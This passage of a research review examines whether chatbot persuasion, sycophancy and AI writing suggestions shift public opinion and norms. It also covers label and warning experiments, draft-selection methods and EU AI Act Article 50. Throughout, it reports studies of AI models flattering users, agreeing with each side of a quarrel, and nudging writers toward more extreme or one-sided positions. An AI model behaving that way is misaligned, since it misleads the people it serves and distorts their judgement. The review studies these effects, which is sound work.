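| 30% of the effect lasts | 0.03 | 16.6% |
| Opposing influences cancel half | 0.015 | 16.2% |

In a city with a million adults, the first row means about 53,000 extra campaigners and the last row about 3,700. The figures are invented, but 30% is a reasonable guess for persistence because it lies between the results of two studies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, roughly 15% remained after five to ten months.

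The example assumes a single exposure, but someone who uses a chatbot every week may be exposed every week. If a share r of the effect remains at the next exposure, and every exposure adds the same d, the total approaches d / (1 − r). With d = 0.2, it levels off at 0.29 if r is 0.3, and at 1.0 if r is 0.8. If half of the people are exposed and half of the effect is cancelled, the average shift across the city is then 0.07 or 0.25 instead of 0.015. Repetition in one direction could therefore matter more than the size of any single effect. But the formula probably exaggerates the total, because someone who has read the case for the charge ten times learns little from reading it again.

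### Who is exposed, and to what

OpenAI's total of 1.2 billion weekly users doesn't measure what people ask about. It includes people who ask only for spreadsheet formulas and so never see an opinion about congestion charges.

The main weakness of experiments as a guide to society is that they pay people to read or chat about a chosen subject. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that the main obstacle to persuading people with AI may be getting them to engage at all. There is some evidence that people will engage without much pressure. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes, although they had already agreed to take part in a study.

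This objection is weaker for search summaries and writing suggestions, which reach people who never chose to discuss anything with an AI.

### Whether the systems push the same way

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tended to move student essays towards support for self-driving cars, so rival products can share a leaning. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied effects across a whole website in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before users in Australia, so the researchers could compare changes in those three countries with changes in Australia over the same weeks.

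By one estimate, AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to it. The median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and petitions became 23% more similar to each other on average. "Implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the usual verbs. But everyone was using the same model with the same hidden instructions, which is likely to produce a lot of convergence.

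*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no convergence in students' writing, although access to AI raised the share of text that looked AI-generated by 22 percentage points. In a later session without access, that difference fell to less than one point. AI search products also rely on quite different sources, so people who ask different products the same question may not be influenced in the same direction.

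A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user towards that user's own view. If ChatGPT tells a man that he was right about a quarrel with his sister, and tells her that she was, the average opinion of who was right stays the same, but the two are less likely to make up. To detect this change, researchers would have to measure how far apart people are, because it would not show up in an average. The best evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together.

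### How long the effects last

Few researchers have tested whether individual effects add up to a change in society. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies in the field expose participants only once, such as by having them rate one message.

Some effects have lasted for weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation with an AI raised people's intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong, by 0.41 standard deviations. The effect was the same size 14 days later. In the moral dilemma experiment by Lyu and colleagues, most of the effect also remained after two weeks. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was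 still present two months later.

Opinions on political issues seem to return further toward where they started than opinions on moral dilemmas do. This may be only because the researchers waited longer before asking again about political issues. Another possible reason is that people keep encountering other views on immigration or taxes in the news and in conversation, but rarely hear a second opinion on a dilemma such as an overcrowded lifeboat.

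People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. The supposed AI adviser was always wrong about one type of image. In the second experiment, people with the adviser misjudged 35% of those images. After it was switched off, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In the third experiment, participants who first practised alone were misled just as much once they got the adviser. But each experiment took place in one session, so the effect may not have lasted until the next day.

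It is also unclear whether effects build up. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after 12 conversations over three weeks, affirmation had changed people's inclination to take problems to the chatbot by d = 0.19. Other experiments have found effects of about this size after one short exposure. The outcomes are too different for a proper comparison, but these results show no sign that effects build up quickly.

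### Whether other influences cancel them

People have feared the power of new media before, and the measured effects have often been small. In 1940, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through a presidential campaign and found that it mostly reinforced voters' existing preferences. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a field experiment on Twitter that replaced people's feeds with ones that leaned the other way politically. Participants engaged more but did not report understanding the other side better.

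This record gives good reason to expect an effect to shrink outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues add that it might shrink because people hear competing views and because being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a survey.

But some media have had lasting effects. Fox News reached some American towns before others in the late 1990s, and the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that it raised the Republican share of the presidential vote in those towns by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Campaign adverts usually compete with the other side's adverts, but viewers of a television channel may hear the same slant every evening, and regular chatbot users could be in a similar position. Nobody runs adverts to counter a writing assistant's preference for moderate wording, so that preference may meet less resistance than a party's slogan.

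The advantage a user gains from AI can also disappear when competitors use it too. Raters judged the Change.org petitions written with access to AI more persuasive and better written, but Corpus and colleagues found that these petitions attracted no more signatures or comments. The share that got a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps visitors have time for only a few petitions, so a better text helps its writer only while other people's texts are worse.

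### From survey answers to conduct

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults to test whether AI changes what people do. Participants spent about seven minutes talking either to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition, such as one on nuclear disarmament, or to an AI that discussed something neutral. To count as having signed, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

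These effects on real behaviour are large, but the attitude results did not predict them. The models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The researchers compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation between attitude change and signing.

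In one study of AI persuasion, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported a petition, while signing rose mainly among people who had. Attitude surveys can therefore overstate the AI's effect by counting changes of mind that may not lead to action, or understate it by missing people who already agreed but whom the AI persuaded to act.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and neither experiment tested anything as demanding as changing a diet. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, but it had no detectable effect on donations about four and a half months later.

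Participants might also guess what the researchers want and oblige them, though this is a less serious worry than forced attention. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) cites evidence that results barely change when researchers reveal an experiment's purpose, and that paying people to confirm the hypothesis does not reliably make them do so. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effects, although that evidence does not come from everyday chatbot use.

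### Feedback between people and AI

A small individual effect could also grow if AI systems learn from people and people then learn from the AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment that created such a loop. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

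The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those 5,000 answers. It chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

Programs amplify a bias most when the human judgements they learn from are inconsistent. If people's answers were random but came out "sad" 53% of the time, a program predicting them would be right most often by always choosing "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a program on random answers with that tilt, it did this. When they added the same tilt to otherwise accurate answers, the program's bias stayed at three points.

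Finally, 50 new people judged each set of faces, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. Before using the program, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While using it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers, and in 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's, so they had learned its bias as well as copying individual answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no detectable change. Participants who believed the program was a person still picked up the bias, but less of it.

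Accurate AI, by contrast, reduced people's errors in another task, in which they estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed people's estimates up by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

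Glickman and Sharot also used a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were White men. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

None of these systems was an LLM, and the researchers did not test whether the bias lasted. They also did not train a second program on responses from the newly biased people, so the experiment does not show that the bias would keep growing. LLMs do learn from people's writing and ratings, and a slight preference for agreement among raters could become a strong one in a chatbot. But developers can interrupt this process. For example, OpenAI's newer models no longer favour "delve", and people now say it less.

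### Wikipedia after ChatGPT

Website data can provide evidence about large numbers of people outside experiments. For *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia article for each of 2,206 popular Wikipedia titles created since 2020. They then compared the Wikipedia articles most similar to GPT-3.5's versions with those least similar. If people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, the most similar articles should have lost more readers after ChatGPT's release.

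Among articles up to six months old, those that resembled ChatGPT's output got about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the trend in the others. They also got about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap arose mostly because activity rose on the dissimilar articles, while activity on the similar ones barely changed.

The comparison can show whether ChatGPT's release coincided with a change in which articles people read, but not what those readers did instead. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so articles about later events would tend to count as dissimilar. Big news stories in 2023 could have raised traffic to those articles for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for each article's length and month of creation, which only partly corrects for this problem. They also cite an earlier analysis of Wikipedia as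 a whole that found no significant fall in activity.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Users across the country lost access at once and not by choice, unlike people who give up a chatbot on their own.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT by comparing 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal who shared their work on the website GitHub. During the ban, Italians' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and novices' output fell by 15.2%. After access returned, Italians reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more than before the ban.

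Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and found almost the reverse for beginners. Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to be active on GitHub in the first two working days after it began. The study covered only four working days after the ban, but this can't fully explain the difference, because Bonabi and colleagues estimated that overall output fell by about 8% in the first week alone. Bonabi and colleagues also measured how much people produced, while Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether they did anything that day, so a novice could have worked on more days and finished less.

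Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still available to Italians during the ChatGPT ban, but Bonabi and colleagues state that neither had launched in Europe. Some Italians probably got round the ban with software that hides a user's location, which would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was.

The ban is good evidence that losing access to an LLM can quickly change the work of a large group, though the direction of the effect on novices is uncertain. It is much weaker evidence about opinions and norms, because neither team asked Italians what they believed, and losing access to a chatbot does not undo what people learned from it. Someone who already thought AI-written apologies were acceptable could have kept thinking so throughout April.

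### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that people are using AI to manipulate others, but that there is little systematic evidence that this is widespread or more effective than human efforts. AI companies that investigated covert campaigns on their own systems found few signs that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the posts that social media users flagged as misleading were classified as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues also note that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, so making text cheaper to produce reduces only part of the expense.

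That judgement is mainly about deliberate manipulation. An email program's suggestions and a chatbot's habit of agreeing are not part of a campaign that investigators could find, and they reach people at no extra distribution cost. The report calls possible broader harms to society from a gradual loss of independent judgement "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to measure them. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the petition experiments. Those experiments strengthen the case that AI can change behaviour, but they used paid participants, so they do not change the judgement about real-world effects.

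### A study that could decide the question

A decisive study would randomise towns instead of individuals, because norms spread between neighbours. A company could switch on a new writing or search feature in half the towns and delay it in the others for at least a year. An independent organisation would survey residents without mentioning AI, asking what they think and what they believe others do and approve of. It would include people who never use LLMs, since they could pick up a changed norm from people who do. Researchers would also collect records of behaviour, such as donations, complaints and attendance at public meetings.

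The study would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d, each half of the study needs about this many people:

15.7 / d² × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of people surveyed in each town, and ρ measures how much people in the same town resemble each other. With 1,000 people per town and ρ = 0.01, detecting a shift of 0.015 would take about 770 towns in each half. Weekly exposure produces a shift of 0.07 if 30% of the effect remains each time, and detecting that would take only about 34 towns in each half. A study of a few dozen towns could therefore detect an effect that builds up, but would miss one that mostly fades.

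*Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four LLMs and had them discuss the same topic, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. This design can track how persuasion develops over time and compare the models, but it can't detect effects that spread to people outside the study.

Only the companies can switch their features on town by town. They often release new features in some places before others, as Change.org did, so they would mainly need to choose the places at random and let outsiders measure the results. It is probably too late to test older features this way, because people in the comparison towns already use them.

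## Labels, warnings and changes to the models

Companies and governments are already trying to limit the effects of generated text, and few will wait for an experiment on whole towns before acting. They can label AI text for its readers, warn users about what a tool may do to them, or change the model so that it produces different text. Suppose an email program keeps suggesting arguments for standardised tests to a school governor as she writes a reply. With a label, her reply would be marked as partly AI-written. With a warning, she would be warned that the suggestions may be one-sided. With a change to the model, the program would suggest arguments against tests as well.

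### Labels on news

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that tested labels. In the first, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. Participants rated either each headline's accuracy or their willingness to share it, on a scale from 1 to 6.

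Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 0.17 points. The effect was similar for true and false headlines. Putting the same label on headlines written by people lowered ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. Labelling false headlines as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, roughly three times the effect of the AI label.

Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, so it roughly cancelled that advantage.

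A text's origin does not determine whether it is true. Labelling every AI-written headline about raw milk would slightly reduce readers' belief in a false claim that the milk cures allergies, but also in a true warning about E. coli. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false content as false, not only as AI-generated.

Their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, examined why the label lowers belief. Some participants got no explanation of the label. The researchers told others that AI had only polished a journalist's text, that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings by about 0.1 points both when people got no explanation and when they were told that AI had done everything. It had no detectable effect when they were told that AI had polished or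 drafted the text.

Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. Participants' answers mostly support this. They tended to agree that the label meant AI had written the whole article (5.1 out of 7 on average), but to disagree that it meant AI had chosen the topic (3.3).

Both experiments recruited participants through Prolific. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a panel drawn at random from British addresses, so its results are a better guide to the general public. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. About half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

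The note lowered accuracy ratings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation. Altay and Gilardi likewise found no sign that labels reduced trust in the news generally or made unlabelled headlines seem more believable.

The penalty may be shrinking as people get used to AI. Half of the British participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. The label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.08 points in that half and about 0.24 points in the other. At the time, 53% of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure, and far more people use it now.

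### Why persuasion survives the label

A label could make readers doubt a text without making its arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

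The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of the participants who got a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no detectable effect on persuasion. Compared with no label, the AI label could have weakened the messages by about two points at most, or a fifth of their effect. Older participants, however, were persuaded less by messages with the AI label than by those with the human label.

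The difference between headlines and arguments probably explains much of this. A headline is a bare claim, and a reader who can't check it has to rely on clues such as its source. A longer message also gives reasons. If it says colleges should pay athletes because they earn the colleges large sums, she can judge that reason whoever wrote it. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI's arguments worked about as well when people knew it was trying to change their minds.

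The drop in accuracy ratings is also small, about 4% of the scale in the British experiment. If persuasion fell by the same proportion, a message that moves opinion by 9.7 points would lose about 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of three points, so a label could slightly weaken a message without contradicting their results.

Their experiment also favoured AI in some ways. The label described the AI as an expert, which may be why it did not lower accuracy ratings as the plainer labels did. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies that few people have firm views on. But studies of other kinds of content have found similar results. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, source labels made no detectable difference to how young people rated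 AI-made adverts against vaping. In *From AI labels to trust*, a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly affect trust in them or willingness to share them.

Labels may therefore hurt the writer's reputation more than they reduce the message's influence. People think less of someone who admits to using AI, but dishonest advice from an AI changed behaviour just as much when readers knew it came from an AI. This would make labels a poor way to protect people from persuasion, though readers may still want to know whether AI wrote what they are reading.

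### Warnings to writers

General warnings about biased writing suggestions failed to protect people's opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that a warning also failed to stop AI-written text from giving a misleading impression of its supposed author. Röttger and colleagues first found that AI made writers seem more extreme than they were, which most writers disliked. They then recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a pop-up notice. These writers had to acknowledge the notice before they edited the AI's paragraph, and again before they chose between that paragraph and their own.

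One version of the notice described changes writers tend to welcome, such as clearer text. Another described unwelcome changes, such as seeming more extreme, and a third described both. Writers who saw no notice edited the AI's paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the notices detectably changed either figure. But with about 160 writers in each group and three paragraphs per writer, the experiment was probably too small to detect a change in preference of less than nine percentage points.

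Röttger and colleagues conclude that writers are unlikely to choose the AI's text out of ignorance. They may accept seeming more extreme to get a clearer paragraph. But the notice described only a general tendency, so a writer who has read it still doesn't know whether AI has made her seem more extreme in the paragraph on her screen, or by how much.

A specific warning might work better. For instance, the program could tell a writer who rated her support for a congestion charge at 70 out of 100 that readers will probably put it at 82. The rebuttals that undid false beliefs in the conspiracy experiments were also specific, although they corrected facts and not tone.

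### Choosing a less extreme draft

Röttger and colleagues next tried to change the text itself, in an experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. Each writer listed reasons for an opinion on each of three political proposals, and an AI turned each list into a paragraph. It wrote one of the three paragraphs in the usual way, one with an extra instruction, and one with a method for choosing among several drafts.

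The extra instruction, 113 words long, told the AI that its writing tends to make people seem more extreme, that most of them dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's position. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The other method used two scoring models, programs that predict human ratings. Developers normally use them to train chatbots, but Röttger and colleagues used them to find the draft that best matched the writer. They trained both on readers' ratings from their main experiment. One predicted where readers would place the author of an AI draft, from 0 (strongly against the proposal) to 100 (strongly for it). The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place her if she wrote the paragraph herself. Since 50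 is neutral, the distance from 50 measures how extreme someone seems:

added extremity = |prediction for the draft − 50| − |prediction for the writer's own paragraph − 50|

The AI produced ten drafts, and the software picked the one with the smallest penalty. The penalty was the size of the change in extremity, multiplied by 0.688 if the draft was too extreme or by 0.448 if it was too moderate. These weights are the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of change.

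Suppose the software predicts that readers would place a supporter of the congestion charge at 70 if she wrote the paragraph herself. Her distance from neutral is 20, and three of the drafts might compare as follows:

| Draft | Predicted position | Distance from 50 | Added extremity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 32 | +12 | 8.3 |
| B | 74 | 24 | +4 | 2.8 |
| C | 65 | 15 | −5 | 2.2 |

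The software would choose draft C, even though B is closer to her position, because more writers object to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate.

This method cut the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. That is impressive given that, in tests, the scoring models' predictions differed from readers' average ratings by about 6 and 9 points, which is about as large as the original added extremity.

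However, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time when the software had chosen it, compared with 58.9% when it came from the usual method. The chosen drafts also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, which writers value. AI's boost shrank by about 27% for both confidence and clarity, and by 17% for knowledge.

Making writing sound less extreme also tends to make it less clear and confident, because readers judge all three qualities from the same words. "The charge will cut traffic" is clearer and more confident than "the charge might cut traffic somewhat", but it also sounds more extreme, so software that avoids extreme drafts will tend to choose hedged ones. The ratings fit this explanation, because the qualities that readers most associated with extremity decreased the most.

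Developers do not have to accept the link between seeming extreme and seeming confident, because it is only partial. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.60, so they share about 36% of their variation (0.60²), and some paragraphs must seem confident without seeming extreme. The software scored drafts only on the writer's position, and a version that also rewarded clarity might keep more of what writers like. Asking the AI for several drafts at once may also have made them worse, which would account for part of the fall in preference.

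For now, a company that adopted this method would offer a more faithful writing assistant that fewer people wanted to use. Röttger and colleagues think developers will have little incentive to adopt the method unless someone resolves this conflict.

### Less agreeable chatbots

Developers face a similar conflict over sycophancy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies in its tests had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o. It soon made GPT-5 warmer too, and reported that this had not increased sycophancy.

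The complaints are weak evidence that people want flattery. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in tone and many other ways, and people who protest online may not be typical users. Tests by Pulipaka and colleagues also suggest that a model can be less sycophantic than its rivals without being cold.

The clearest sign of progress in 2026 is Anthropic's report that sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice had halved, but that figure does not measure whether users noticed or liked the change. Recent models still often give in when users insist.

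### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires some labelling. The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 still took effect on 2 August, except that companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that this grace period has expired, so all of Article 50 was in force by 5 December 2026.

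The table lists the duties relevant to text, based on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A provider is a company or other body that offers an AI system under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally.

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
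| Put a machine-readable mark in generated content and make it detectable | Provider | Standard editing, very short output, computer code |
| Label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

Deployers must also label deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

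Readers can't see a machine-readable mark the way they can see a label. For example, an LLM can choose certain words slightly more often, following a secret pattern that only software can detect. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text.

Readers tend to assume that AI wrote the whole of a labelled article. They will be right more often if publishers use the exception for reviewed text and label only what nobody has properly checked. The exception also gives publishers a reason to check articles, because labels make articles seem less accurate. The European Commission requires a deliberate examination of the substance, so correcting the spelling is not enough.

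However, review may not remove the effects that Röttger and colleagues found. The writers in that study read every AI paragraph, could change anything, and still approved text that made them seem more extreme. A professional editor with legal responsibility would probably be more careful, but might look for factual errors and miss a shift in tone.

### Effects outside the law's reach

Article 50 covers the origin of a text, but many of the effects found in experiments depend on what the text says. A man who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with his sister already knows that he is talking to a machine, but knowing this doesn't make the reply less one-sided. Someone reading a summary headed "AI Overview" is in the same position. The Act separately bans manipulative AI techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a habit of agreeing with users would rarely qualify.

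Other cases fall outside the duties to inform and label because of how the text reaches people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind courts, exclude text auto-completion from the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. That duty therefore doesn't require the school governor's email program to notify her that its suggestions come from AI.

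The same duty does not cover AI output that another person passes on, such as the landlord's letter about a rent increase. The landlord counts as a deployer because he uses AI for business, but he has to label only text that he publishes. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* notes that the draft guidelines did not treat private messages as published. The tenant could still find a machine-readable mark, but only if he suspects AI, finds the right detection tool, and the mark has survived the landlord's changes. A friend who writes a condolence note with AI does not have to label it either, because the Act exempts purely personal use.

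On the village forum, the duty to disclose AI use can depend on whether an AI agent or a person posts the comments. The provider of an AI agent that argues with residents about dog leads must ensure that the agent identifies itself as AI. But a resident who generates 50 comments and posts them under invented names is probably acting in a personal capacity and need not label any of them. Either could create the false impression that most dog owners ignore the lead rule.

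The marks could at least help researchers measure exposure. Researchers now use the frequency of words such as "these", or unreliable detection software, to estimate how much text LLMs have written. Reliable marks would let them count some generated text directly, and the European Commission lists independent researchers among those who should benefit from marking. They would still miss text generated before the rules took effect and text that lost its marks in editing.
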